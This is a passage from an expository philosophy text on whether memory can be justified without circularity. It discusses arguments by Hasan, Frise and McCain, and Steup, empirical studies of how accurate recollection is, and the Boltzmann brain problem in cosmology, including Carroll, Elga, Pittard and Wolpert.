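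In 1960, Robert Coburn used Harrod's own rule to argue against him. Suppose a man seems to remember that a sound has been going on for several minutes, and he still hears it. Harrod would count this as evidence that the man's memory is correct. But perhaps the sound has been stopping and starting every ten minutes for the past ten hours, and it started again only thirty seconds ago. The man's memory would then be mistaken, but because this pattern has lasted much longer, it would make the present sound even more likely by Harrod's rule.

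Suppose that a pattern that has lasted *T* seconds has a chance of *T*/(*T* + 1) of lasting one more second. The chance is 180/181, or about 99.4%, if the sound has gone on for three minutes, and 36,030/36,031, or about 99.997%, if it began ten hours and thirty seconds ago. The difference is too small to give the man much reason to think his memory is mistaken. But it also shows that hearing the sound gives him no reason to prefer the accurate memory, so if he has such a reason, he must have had it before he listened.

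Coburn considered whether the man could prefer the accurate memory because it describes a simpler past. He worried that this would count against memory in general, because many of our memories are of complicated experiences.

### Hasan's argument from a single moment

Hasan revised Harrod's argument by including the apparent memory among the facts that we have to explain. He limits his argument to episodic memories of how things seemed, and leaves open whether anything outside the mind caused them. In his main example he seems to remember the sound of crickets. He mentions that it turned out to come from small frogs, which makes no difference to the argument. Applied to a woman sitting in her garden, it goes roughly like this:

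1. She seems to remember that she has been hearing chirping for some time.
2. She hears chirping now. Of all the experiences she could be having, this is the kind she should expect if her memory is correct.
3. The best explanation of this match is that she did hear chirping earlier, and that this is why she seems to remember it.
4. So her memory is probably correct.
5. If a real connection between past experience and memory produced this match, there would probably have been a match even if she had seemed to remember something else.
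6. So her apparent memories in general are probably correct.

To support the fifth step, Hasan imagines that he thinks of a number between zero and a billion and Raymond correctly tells him it is 801,044,193. This one success is a good reason to think that Raymond can somehow read or influence Hasan's mind, and that he would have got other numbers right too.

Coburn's stopping and starting sound would explain why the woman hears chirping now, but not why she seems to remember the same kind of sound. A skeptic could suppose that a deceiver arranged both. Hasan replies that the deceiver would need separate connections to her memory and her present experience. On the ordinary explanation, the earlier chirping caused the memory, and the present chirping is just more of the same sound.

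A harder possibility is that the present sound causes the memory. Hearing the chirping might make her feel that she has been hearing it for a while, much as people with déjà vu feel that they have lived through the present moment before. If so, the memory would match the sound even though it was false, and the match would be no better evidence than the matches in Roxanne's notebook after she copied the tank's levels from her gas gauge.

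Hasan answers that this wouldn't explain why she also remembers other things, such as the first part of a song that is still playing or pulling up the chair she is sitting on. This helps, but it means the simplest version of the argument doesn't work by itself, because she has to consider several different memories at once. That brings back Moon's worry that an argument strong enough to support its conclusion will be too complicated to follow without memory.

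Moon also objected to Harrod that one successful prediction is too little evidence for trusting memory in general, and that anyone who adds a second has to remember the first. Hasan discusses a similar objection, using the example of Norman, who suddenly feels that the President is in New York and then learns from the television news that he is. Nobody would conclude from this that Norman is clairvoyant. Hasan thinks this is because Norman knows enough about presidents for the match not to be very surprising, whereas the woman could have had any of countless experiences. But if she sets aside everything she has learned, it is unclear how she could judge how surprising the match in her own case is.

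She also has to grasp all six steps within the specious present. Hasan mentions research suggesting that we can attend to only about four things at a time, and admits that the argument seems to involve at least that many. He replies that people can group several things and attend to them as one, but he grants that psychologists might find evidence that defeats his argument.

Another objection is that she needs memory to understand the concepts in the argument. Hasan replies that her reasoning may need memory to take place but not to be justified. Someone can be justified in believing that circles have no corners even if God gave her the idea of a circle a moment ago. This is a good answer about concepts but a less convincing one about premises, because if she no longer has the second step in mind when she reaches the sixth, she has to rely on her memory of it as part of her evidence.

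So the argument avoids relying on memory only for someone who can grasp all of it at once. It also depends on the match not being a coincidence, as it would be for a brain that had formed by chance a moment ago. Hasan accepts that the argument may provide only modest support, but says that if you are trying to lift yourself by your own bootstraps, even a millimeter is an achievement. Once the woman has some justification for trusting her memory, she can rely on it in longer arguments that give her further reason to trust it.

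Michael Huemer objected in 1999 that anyone who relies on an argument for the reliability of memory has to use it every time she remembers something. If she only recalled having once proved memory reliable, she would already be trusting her memory. Hasan agrees that recalling the proof wouldn't be enough, but thinks she can be rational without using the argument each time, as long as it is available to her. He compares it to a home we can return to even though we are often out. But she would have to take in the whole argument again to return to it without relying on memory, so she would be in much the same position as Descartes when he had stopped attending to his proof of God.

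### A skeptic needs beliefs to criticize

Frise and McCain defend conditional reliability, which is a more modest goal. Their argument is a dilemma for the skeptic, followed by an inference to the best explanation:

1. Either memory works well enough for us to have beliefs, or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, we have no memory beliefs, so we have no unjustified ones, and skepticism about memory is harmless.
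3. If it does, memory works at least moderately well, because it provides the information and concepts that we need in order to have beliefs.
4. The best explanation of this is that memory is conditionally reliable.

Frise and McCain consider the situation in the second step harmless, though having no beliefs at all may sound worse than having unjustified ones. They argue that creatures without working memories would have no concepts and could not even suspend judgment, so they would have no more unjustified beliefs than a piece of granite has. Since the skeptic complains that our memory beliefs are unjustified, she has to accept that we have memory beliefs.

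The fourth step depends on simplicity. Frise and McCain think that if beliefs go into memory and come out again, it is simplest to suppose that they change very little on the way, because changing them would take an extra mechanism. They compare memory to a refrigerator. If a cauliflower is still cool after two hours inside, we conclude that the refrigerator works in general, not only for cauliflower.

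But a refrigerator needs a mechanism to keep its contents as they are. If it breaks down, the food gets warm without any extra mechanism. Memory could likewise keep our concepts while the details of our beliefs decayed, leaving us with many false beliefs. The constructive view of episodic memory also makes it risky to assume that what comes out is much like what went in. Frise and McCain accept that memory may alter what it stores, but say that it may do so in ways that make it work better. That may well be true, but psychologists would have to show this by experiment, because it doesn't follow from the simplicity of a memory that changes nothing.

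A strength of the argument is that it doesn't defend every source of belief. We can't use it to defend wishful thinking or perception, because we could have beliefs however badly either worked. So although memory is harder to defend than sight in most ways, it has the advantage that without it skeptics would have no beliefs to criticize.

Frise and McCain admit that we use memory to follow their argument, but they say that memory only enables us to think about the argument and that none of the premises rests on it. They add that even if the argument is circular, this doesn't undermine it, because no one could defend such a basic faculty without using it. This is a reasonable excuse for using memory, but it would be equally reasonable if memory were unreliable. They also say they haven't shown that our memory beliefs are justified, because a skeptic can still question the beliefs that went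 into memory.

### If circularity is vicious, what about a car?

Matthias Steup thinks that nobody can defend their memory without using it. In *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, he argues that if this kind of circularity is vicious, no cogent argument could show that anything is reliable, including a car.

The same problem would arise for a car, even though nobody uses a car to find out whether it is reliable. Suppose a woman argues that her car is reliable because it has started every morning for six years. She knows this from her eyes, ears and memory. If she may not rely on them until she has shown that they are reliable, and every argument that they are reliable is circular, then she can't show that her car is reliable either.

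Someone who distrusts circular arguments can avoid this conclusion by letting the woman rely on her memory without first showing that it is reliable. Her argument about the car is then good, even if a similar argument about her memory would not be. So the example shows how much we would lose if we rejected circular arguments and also required an argument in favor of every source, not that circular arguments are acceptable. Some skeptics might accept that loss, but few people who start out worrying about memory expect to lose ordinary judgments such as which car to recommend.

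Steup rejects some circular arguments. He thinks it is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, and dogmatic to trust a witness solely because the witness claims to be reliable. But if a witness gives a lot of testimony, we can judge his reliability by examining it critically. We can do something similar with memory. If a man remembers parking on the third floor of a building that he also remembers as having only two, he has discovered by memory alone that one of his memories is wrong. Roxanne could never discover an error in her gauge by using the gauge alone. A careful liar can keep his story consistent, though, so consistency is only limited evidence of truth.

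Moon also allows some circular support for memory. He adopts Bergmann's idea that circularity is harmless unless we doubt the source or ought to, and he thinks we have no good reason to doubt memory in general. He admits, though, that something about such support still feels illegitimate to him.

### Checking recollections against a record

We can have reasons to doubt memory in particular circumstances even if we have no reason to doubt it in general. Moon's examples are a man recalling how witty he was at a party where he was drunk, and a 1995 experiment in which people studied lists of related words. After reading words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often recalled "sleep", which was not on the list. Such experiments show particular weaknesses in memory, but they don't measure how often people are right about ordinary events.

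Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, tested this with two real events whose details they knew. According to Baycrest, the institute where they worked, one was a 30-minute audio-guided tour of art and other items on display there, and two days later participants told the researchers everything they could remember about it. The other was a scripted procedure that Baycrest employees had gone through between one month and three years earlier. According to TheScienceBreaker, which gives two years as the longest delay, the procedure was the fitting of a respiratory mask, and the researchers divided each account into details and checked every verifiable one against what had happened.

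Between 93% and 95% of the details people recalled were accurate, regardless of their age or how long ago the event was. They recalled fewer details if they were older or if more time had passed. The Association for Psychological Science reports that even at best they recalled only about a quarter of the experience.

These figures are for single details. If each detail has a 94% chance of being correct, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten details are all correct is 0.94^10, or about 54%. A mostly accurate witness may therefore often get something wrong. The participants also chose what to mention, so they could leave out anything they were unsure of.

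In *How accurate is our memory?*, Diamond warns that people recalled the events in "clean" conditions, without misinformation, easily confused events or leading questions. Newswise's *Memories of past events retain remarkable fidelity even as we age* reports that a companion study found older adults were less likely than younger ones to remember the order of events.

People do worse in less favorable conditions. In *Individual differences in susceptibility to false memories for COVID-19 fake news*, about 23% of participants (845 people) reported remembering at least one news story that the researchers had made up, and about 98% remembered at least one true story. In a 2023 experiment described in *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, people visited two areas of a campus, then told an interviewer the truth about one and lied about the other.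 When they later told the truth about both, they correctly recalled 46% of the key details for the area they had been truthful about and 33% for the one they had lied about. The 46% and 33% measure how much people remembered, so we can't compare them directly with the 93% to 95% in the Baycrest study.

The Baycrest study is good evidence that people's recollections of ordinary events are mostly accurate when nobody has misled them. It is weaker evidence of how well memory preserves beliefs. If someone misheard the guide and remembered exactly what she thought she had heard, the researchers would have counted an error even though her memory had preserved her belief.

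The participants could have done badly, because the facts about the tour did not depend on what they remembered. This makes the study a much better test than Roxanne's, and more like an optician's eye test. But the researchers had to see and hear to check the details, and they needed memory, or records they trusted, to know whom each recording came from and when that person had taken the tour. The study therefore can't be used to answer someone who doubts all perception and memory at once. If the world had begun five minutes ago, the recordings, the scores and the article would all be just as they are, but nobody would have taken the tour.

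## Boltzmann brains: physics that casts doubt on memory and perception, 2000 to 2026

Russell had no evidence for his hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago with our memories already in place. Since about 2000, physicists have worried that one of their best theories gives us evidence for something similar. If the universe lasts long enough, the random motion of particles should occasionally assemble a working brain with apparent memories of a life that nobody lived. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Some theories predict that such brains will vastly outnumber the ones that evolved, and anyone who accepts such a theory needs a reason to think that her own brain is not a Boltzmann brain.

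### Why chance might produce more brains than evolution

If we shuffle an ordered deck of cards, it soon becomes disordered, because far more arrangements are disordered than ordered. Boltzmann gave a similar explanation for the second law of thermodynamics, the law that entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to increase. But if we kept shuffling for long enough, the deck would eventually return to perfect order by chance. Likewise, particles that have spread out evenly will sometimes come together by chance.

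In the 1890s, Boltzmann suggested that the visible universe might have arisen by accident, and credited the idea to his former assistant, Schuetz. According to Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the astronomer Arthur Eddington noticed a flaw in this idea in 1931. Small accidents are enormously more common than large ones, just as a shuffled deck has its four aces together far more often than it has every card in order. So if we are here by chance, we should expect to find ourselves in the smallest accident that could contain an observer, not under a sky full of galaxies. In 2004, Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo concluded that the typical observer would then be a single brain in otherwise empty space.

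For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no need to worry about Boltzmann brains, because they expected the universe either to collapse long before chance could produce a brain or to expand until nothing was left to make one from. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space contains a small, constant amount of energy. If so, the expansion will probably go on forever, and space will never cool below a tiny fixed temperature. That faint warmth could keep producing chance arrangements of matter, including brains.

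Carroll estimates the chance of a brain forming in a given region at about one in e^(10^66), which is so small that it hardly matters whether the chance is per second or per billion years. A universe that ended at about its present age would almost certainly contain no Boltzmann brains. But if it lasted much longer than 10^(10^66) years, it could contain enough of them to far outnumber even 10^124 ordinary observers, Carroll's generous upper limit for a region the size of the one we can see.

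Physicists disagree about whether these brains would form. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that empty space would settle into a state in which nothing happens, although he admits that this depends on disputed questions about quantum mechanics. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) argues that ordinary observers vastly outnumber Boltzmann brains if we describe the expansion of the universe differently. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) points out that if there are infinitely many Boltzmann brains, it is unclear how to compare the numbers. Still, cosmologists continue to test theories by comparing these numbers. For example, *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) calculates how quickly a repeating universe would have to cycle for ordinary observers to remain in the majority.

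### Why their memories would be worthless

A photograph of a birthday party is evidence of the party because the party helped to cause it. If particles formed the same photograph by chance, there would almost certainly have been no party, because an accident that also produced a party would have to be much larger and therefore much rarer. The same is true of a memory of a party. A Boltzmann brain might seem to remember going to school and reading a book about cosmology, but neither would have happened.

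We can't rule this out by looking around, because such a check relies on memory, which is one of the things in doubt. Carroll imagines a scientist who detects the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a second, and finds it still there. If her surroundings had come together by chance, the radiation should have vanished. But in a universe full of such accidents, most observers who seem to remember making this check came together by chance with that memory already in place.

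Another argument leads to a similar conclusion without involving the distant future. The basic laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Suppose we know only these laws and that an ice cream is now half melted. The reasoning that leads us to expect it to be more melted in a few minutes would also lead us to conclude it was more melted a few minutes ago. As *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) explains, a memory of a more solid ice cream would then probably be false. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* applies this reasoning to history. Entropy was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now, so on Boltzmann's suggestion, chance would produce our century, with its copies of Shakespeare's plays, far more often than it would produce the century in which Shakespeare started writing them.

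Physicists usually avoid this conclusion by assuming that the universe began with very low entropy. They call this assumption the past hypothesis.

### The argument that you are probably one

Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, sets out the traditional argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Science appears to give strong support to the claim that most brains with experiences just like yours are Boltzmann brains, so you should be very confident that this claim is true.
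2. If it is true, you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.
3. So you should be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain.
4. If you should be confident of that, perception and memory do not justify your beliefs.

The second step relies on a rule about credence, or degree of confidence. Under this rule, if the world contains two observers and your evidence fits both equally well, you should give equal credence to being either one. So if 999 of the 1,000 observers with experiences exactly like yours are Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 99.9%. David Builes defends the rule by pointing out that the two possibilities belong to the same world. All the facts about that world are the same either way, so neither possibility is a simpler theory than the other.

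This also assumes that a brain's experiences depend only on what happens inside it, so that a perfect copy of your brain would have the same experiences. And it assumes that your evidence consists only of those experiences. Disjunctivists reject this, so they can say that a woman who sees a hand has evidence inconsistent with her being a Boltzmann brain.

In *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, Maggiani objects that this reply protects too little of our knowledge. A universe that lasted long enough would also contain people, solar systems and even galaxies that came together by chance. People in such a galaxy could see real hands and read real books, but they would be wrong about the Big Bang. So even if seeing a hand gives us knowledge of the hand, we might still not know about the distant past.

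### A theory that destroys its own evidence

Carroll doesn't think we should conclude that we are Boltzmann brains. We believe the theory that predicts them because we remember, or have read about, what astronomers observed. If we are Boltzmann brains, those memories are worthless, and we have no reason to believe the theory. Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. He says such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed."

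Carroll admits that no observation can show that we are not Boltzmann brains, since any observation might be part of the accident that produced us. He recommends giving theories that predict mostly Boltzmann brains a probability of zero, or very close to it, before we look at the evidence, so that no evidence can make them likely. A cosmologist who finds that her theory makes this prediction should change it or look for a better one.

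Maggiani reports two objections to this rule. Matthew Kotzen points out that a theory can be self-undermining without being improbable. Suppose a group of people controls all of someone's evidence, including her evidence about the group. She could never have a trustworthy reason to believe that they do, but in some circumstances it might be quite likely.

In the other objection, Adam Elga imagines a machine that will create huge numbers of deluded observers, for example inside a computer, if its sensors ever detect a nuclear war. If we must give almost no credence to theories on which most observers are deluded, then once the machine is running, we must be almost certain that there will never be a nuclear war. But running the machine wouldn't prevent one.

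### The pill that scrambles labels

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that the instability is an illusion. In his example, someone swallows a pill from a bottle that she is fairly sure contains aspirin. She then looks at the label, which seems to say that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles.

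If she concludes that she has taken Labelscramble, she can't trust her reading of the label, which led her to that conclusion. If she concludes that she hasn't, she has no reason to distrust her eyes, so she should believe the label and conclude that she has. Neither belief seems stable. Elga shows that what she should believe depends on the probabilities she assigned before reading the label.

**Version 1.** Before reading the label, she is certain that the bottle is accurately labeled, that she has taken nothing else, that her eyes are perfect unless she takes a hallucinogen, and that Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around. If the label really says "Labelscramble", she has taken it, because the label is accurate. If she is hallucinating, she has also taken it, because nothing else could have caused the hallucination. So she can be certain she has taken it, whether or not she is reading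 the label correctly.

In the second version, she begins with small doubts about many things. The bottle might contain Labelscramble or some other hallucinogen, someone might have put the wrong label on it, or her eyes might be failing. Suppose there are 50 such possibilities, at most one of which can be true, and she gives each a probability of 0.1%. She is then 95% confident that nothing is wrong. Suppose also that each of the 50 was equally likely to make her see this label, and that she would almost certainly not have seen it if nothing was wrong. After she sees it, she should give each of the 50 possibilities a probability of about 2%, for a total of almost 100%. She should be nearly certain that something is wrong, but about 98% confident that she hasn't taken Labelscramble.

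**Version 3** is like Version 2, but she knows that Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, which are almost always gibberish, whereas a mislabeled bottle always carries the label of some real drug. If there are 10,000 drugs, a mislabeled bottle has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying this label. If each hallucinated character is one of 26 letters or a space, the chance of hallucinating this exact text is less than one in 10^143. So reading a clear description of Labelscramble is overwhelming evidence that she has not taken it, though it is still strong evidence that something is wrong.

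In each version, her evidence is that she had a certain experience, and she can ask what probably caused it without assuming it was accurate. Similarly, a cook whose thermometer reads 900 degrees in a pan of soup can conclude that the thermometer is broken without first believing that the soup is at 900 degrees. The eight ball that answers "No" when asked whether it is reliable is another example. A perfectly reliable ball would never give that answer, so we can know that the ball isn't perfectly reliable without trusting it.

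### From the pill to the universe

Elga then applies this to cosmology. If we reject the equal-credence rule, we can believe that the universe contains countless Boltzmann brains and remain confident that we are not among them. The theory then gives us no reason to distrust our memories, so the instability does not arise.

If we accept the rule, we can't be confident both that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and that we are ordinary human beings. The remaining possibilities include that we are ordinary people in a smaller universe and that we are Boltzmann brains in a large one. Don Page and others have pointed out that a brain assembled by chance could have almost any experience, and that most of these would be a jumble. Someone with a long, orderly experience of reading about astronomy is therefore much more likely to be an ordinary person, just as a readable label counts against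 Labelscramble in Version 3. On this reasoning, we should conclude that the universe is too small or short-lived for Boltzmann brains, even though astronomers' evidence seems to suggest otherwise.

If that evidence were extraordinarily strong, it might be hard to believe that ordinary people in a small universe would come across it. Then we would be in a situation like Version 2. We should be confident that something was wrong, but not confident of any one explanation, such as that we were dreaming, insane, victims of a conspiracy or Boltzmann brains. Elga can find a situation like Version 1, in which we should believe that we are Boltzmann brains, only by making assumptions he considers implausible. Even then the belief would be stable, because it would rest on how likely such a brain was to have our experiences rather than on the accuracy of our memories.

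This is a good answer to the claim that our beliefs about cosmology are bound to be unstable, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts perception and memory in general, because it depends on how likely we think the possibilities are before we consider our evidence. The woman who took the pill knew about bottles and labels from years of experience. We can't draw on such experience when the question is whether any of it happened, so we have to judge without it that ordinary lives are reasonably likely.

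*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that without a prior leaning towards orderly explanations, we would have to conclude that we were probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contained none. With such a leaning, we could go on reasoning as we do now even if we knew that the universe was full of them. The paper concludes that we should not judge theories by how many Boltzmann brains they predict.

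### Must we give equal credence to our duplicates?

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, argue that we can accept the cosmology without worrying that we are Boltzmann brains. They assume that philosophers have already answered traditional skepticism and ask whether evidence for Boltzmann brains revives it. Suppose someone starts with odds of 100 to 1 against being a Boltzmann brain. Her experiences would make the odds even only if they were 100 times as likely for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer. But her experiences are orderly, which makes them less likely for a Boltzmann brain. Her evidence should therefore make her more confident that she is an ordinary observer, even if it also shows that she has countless duplicates.

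This conflicts with the equal-credence rule, which they reject. Pittard explains one of their objections to it. Let H be the claim that at least 99% of the brains with exactly your evidence are Boltzmann brains. Then:

1. By the rule, you should be more confident that you are a Boltzmann brain if H is true than if it is false.
2. If you are a Boltzmann brain, your evidence is random and has no bearing on H. Since H is improbable to begin with, its probability is less than a half if you are a Boltzmann brain.
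3. It follows that the probability of H is also less than a half if you are an ordinary observer with excellent evidence for it.

The conclusion seems absurd, because if an astronomer's eyes, memory and instruments are perfectly reliable, there should be no limit on how confident she can become about what the universe contains. Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore reject the rule as false.

Pittard accepts that the conclusion follows and is absurd, but thinks the mistake is in the second step. H is about brains with *your* evidence, not about brains in general. Suppose you seem to remember tossing 100 fair coins and getting 100 tails. A reliable observer who tossed 100 coins would have about a one in 10^30 chance of getting this result. A Boltzmann brain that seemed to remember tossing 100 coins would be as likely to "remember" 100 tails as any other number of tails, a chance of about one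 in 101. Even if only a tenth of all brains with orderly experiences were Boltzmann brains, almost any brain with this memory would be one, and H would be very probable.

Evidence that strongly supports H would be just as surprising for a reliable observer in a universe with few Boltzmann brains. So learning that a brain with that evidence came together by chance does not leave H improbable. Pittard adds that the same argument would go wrong for someone who picked a character at random from a computer simulation in which some characters had reliable beliefs and others had random ones. That person would not be uncertain about which observer they are, so the rule can't be the source of the error.

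This seems to answer the objection, but as Pittard recognizes, it doesn't prove the rule. People who think that seeing a hand gives them evidence that a Boltzmann brain lacks can accept the rule and still deny that the rule makes them 99.9% confident of being a Boltzmann brain.

### Pittard's new argument

Pittard agrees that the traditional argument fails. Your only reason to think that you are probably a Boltzmann brain is what cosmologists seem to have reported, and if you are one, you have no idea what cosmologists have reported. But he thinks that philosophers have stopped worrying too soon. Suppose it appears to you that cosmologists agree that their well-supported theories predict huge numbers of Boltzmann brains with experiences like yours. Then one of the following must be true:

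- There really will be such numbers of Boltzmann brains.
- Cosmologists do agree on this prediction, but it is false.
- The prediction is false and cosmologists don't agree on it, so you have somehow been misled about what they think.

If you accept the equal-credence rule, you can't believe the first without losing trust in your memory and senses. Believing the third is little better, because if it were true, you would be dreaming, hallucinating or the target of an elaborate hoax. You can keep your ordinary beliefs only by being confident that the cosmologists are wrong. Pittard argues that such confidence would be unreasonable if the evidence for their theories seemed strong enough.

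Pittard compares this to collecting 100 coins from places such as a dry cleaner's, a couch and a public fountain, taking them to lonely woods, and tossing each one once. They all land tails. It is hard to believe that this happened by chance, and harder still to see how anyone could have tampered with all the coins. Pittard thinks it might then be more reasonable to believe that you were dreaming, even though you gave this almost no credence when you woke up. Similarly, if the evidence for Boltzmann brains seemed as strong as our evidence that there is more than one galaxy, it might be more reasonable to think that you were deceived about the evidence than to think that all the scientists were.

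He concedes that the current evidence is much too weak for this. Cosmology is unsettled, and it would not be very surprising if the standard theory were wrong about the remote future.

There are two reasons to doubt that stronger evidence would have the effect he describes. We think scientists are rarely wrong about well-supported theories because we remember, or have read about, how often they have been right. If you are dreaming, these memories may be part of the dream. In reply to a related worry, Pittard says that a dream may leave your power of reasoning intact, but good reasoning can't tell you how often scientists are right. He would have to argue that scientists are unlikely to be wrong about well-supported theories without relying on the history of science.

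Believing that the prediction is false may also be easier than it seems. Maggiani argues that we should trust the standard cosmological theory only over a limited range of times. Physicists can treat water as a continuous substance when they study waves, even though this description fails at the scale of molecules. Similarly, a theory could describe the first 14 billion years of the universe very well and fail after 10^(10^66) years. Someone who says this accepts astronomers' observations but refuses to extend the theory far beyond the range in which it has been tested. This seems the most sensible response at present, though it would be harder to defend if a deeper theory, well supported by other evidence, made the same prediction.

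### Circular reasoning about memory and entropy

The past hypothesis, that the universe began with very low entropy, seems to offer a more direct reply, though physicists have found this reply hard to support without circular reasoning. If the hypothesis is true, entropy has been rising ever since, and our memories can be genuine.

Footprints on a beach are evidence that somebody walked there because sand doesn't arrange itself into footprints. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, argue that memories which tell us about the past but not the future depend on the second law in a similar way, at least in every example of this kind they discuss. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, describe the resulting circle:

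1. Our memories and records are reliable only because the second law holds.
2. The second law holds because entropy was very low in the distant past.
3. We know that entropy was low in the distant past only from records of what scientists have observed.

We therefore need to trust our records to find out that they are trustworthy. Wolpert and colleagues stress that this shows only that we can't establish the three claims without first assuming something, not that any of them is false.

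They also argue that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the past hypothesis have the same form. Boltzmann's mathematics implies that if entropy is low at one moment, and we take nothing else as given, it was probably higher both before and after. The mathematics doesn't determine which moment to start from. If we start from the present, our memories are probably false, but if we start from the Big Bang, we get the history scientists believe in.

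We could also hypothesize that entropy has been rising only since the year 1000. Records from the last thousand years would then be reliable, including records of every modern experiment. But Julius Caesar and Alfred the Great would never have existed, and their supposed deeds would be described in books that came together by chance. Carroll's charge of instability doesn't apply to this hypothesis, because anyone who believes it can still trust the physics that led her to it.

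Wolpert and colleagues think we should use all the data we trust, and so start from both the Big Bang and the present. Depending on the exact figures, this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But it may also imply that entropy was falling slightly in the very recent past, which contradicts the second law as usually understood. They take no side on whether we are Boltzmann brains. They say we have more reason to believe in the second law only because we trust our observations of the early universe.

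Two of them were more reassuring in an earlier paper, *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (Rovelli and Wolpert 2024), which says that the circle is harmless "as long as the resulting picture remains coherent, effective and predictive." But the hypothesis that the world began in the year 1000 is also coherent, and it would lead us to expect the same results from our experiments. Rovelli and Wolpert set such hypotheses aside because no present data could confirm or refute them. A better reason may be that a real Roman Empire would explain why the ruins, coins and chronicles agree. The same reason counts against a world five minutes old.

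### Using science for and against the skeptic

Rovelli and Wolpert's main argument is a dilemma for anyone who uses physics to cast doubt on memory. If our records are reliable, we know the laws of physics, but then we are not Boltzmann brains. If they aren't, we have no reason to believe those laws, and so no reason to expect Boltzmann brains. They warn that "doubting selectively leads to shaky conclusions," and compare the argument for Boltzmann brains to a murder case in which one security video makes a man look guilty and another shows a robber committing the murder. A secret service could get the man convicted by hiding the second video.

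Stroud's skeptic would answer that she assumes the physics only to reject it. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it shows only that we must give up at least one of the assumptions that led to the contradiction. These include a theory about the very distant future, the equal-credence rule, and the view that our evidence consists only of our experiences. All of them are much less certain than that we had breakfast this morning, so we can reply, as Moore did to Russell about the pencil, that it is more reasonable to reject one of them than to doubt the breakfast.

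This reply is easier to make here than against the doubts that Russell and Quine traced to science. Those doubts came from optics and physiology, and we can't give up the discovery that we see by means of light without giving up many other beliefs. We can stop believing a prediction about what will happen after 10^(10^66) years and keep almost all of our other beliefs.

Quine's claim that we may use science to answer doubts that come from science also works fairly well here. If physicists discovered that the universe will end too soon for Boltzmann brains to form, people who worried only because of cosmology would no longer have a reason to worry. The discovery would not help someone who thinks the mere possibility of false memories is enough for doubt, because her doubt never depended on how many Boltzmann brains there are.

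Pittard's coin example is still a useful warning to those who reply that we may trust our faculties until we have a reason not to. Our own orderly experience could give us such a reason, even without a skeptic's argument. Someone who watched 100 ordinary coins land tails in the woods ought to wonder whether she was awake, however reliable her eyes and memory had been until then.
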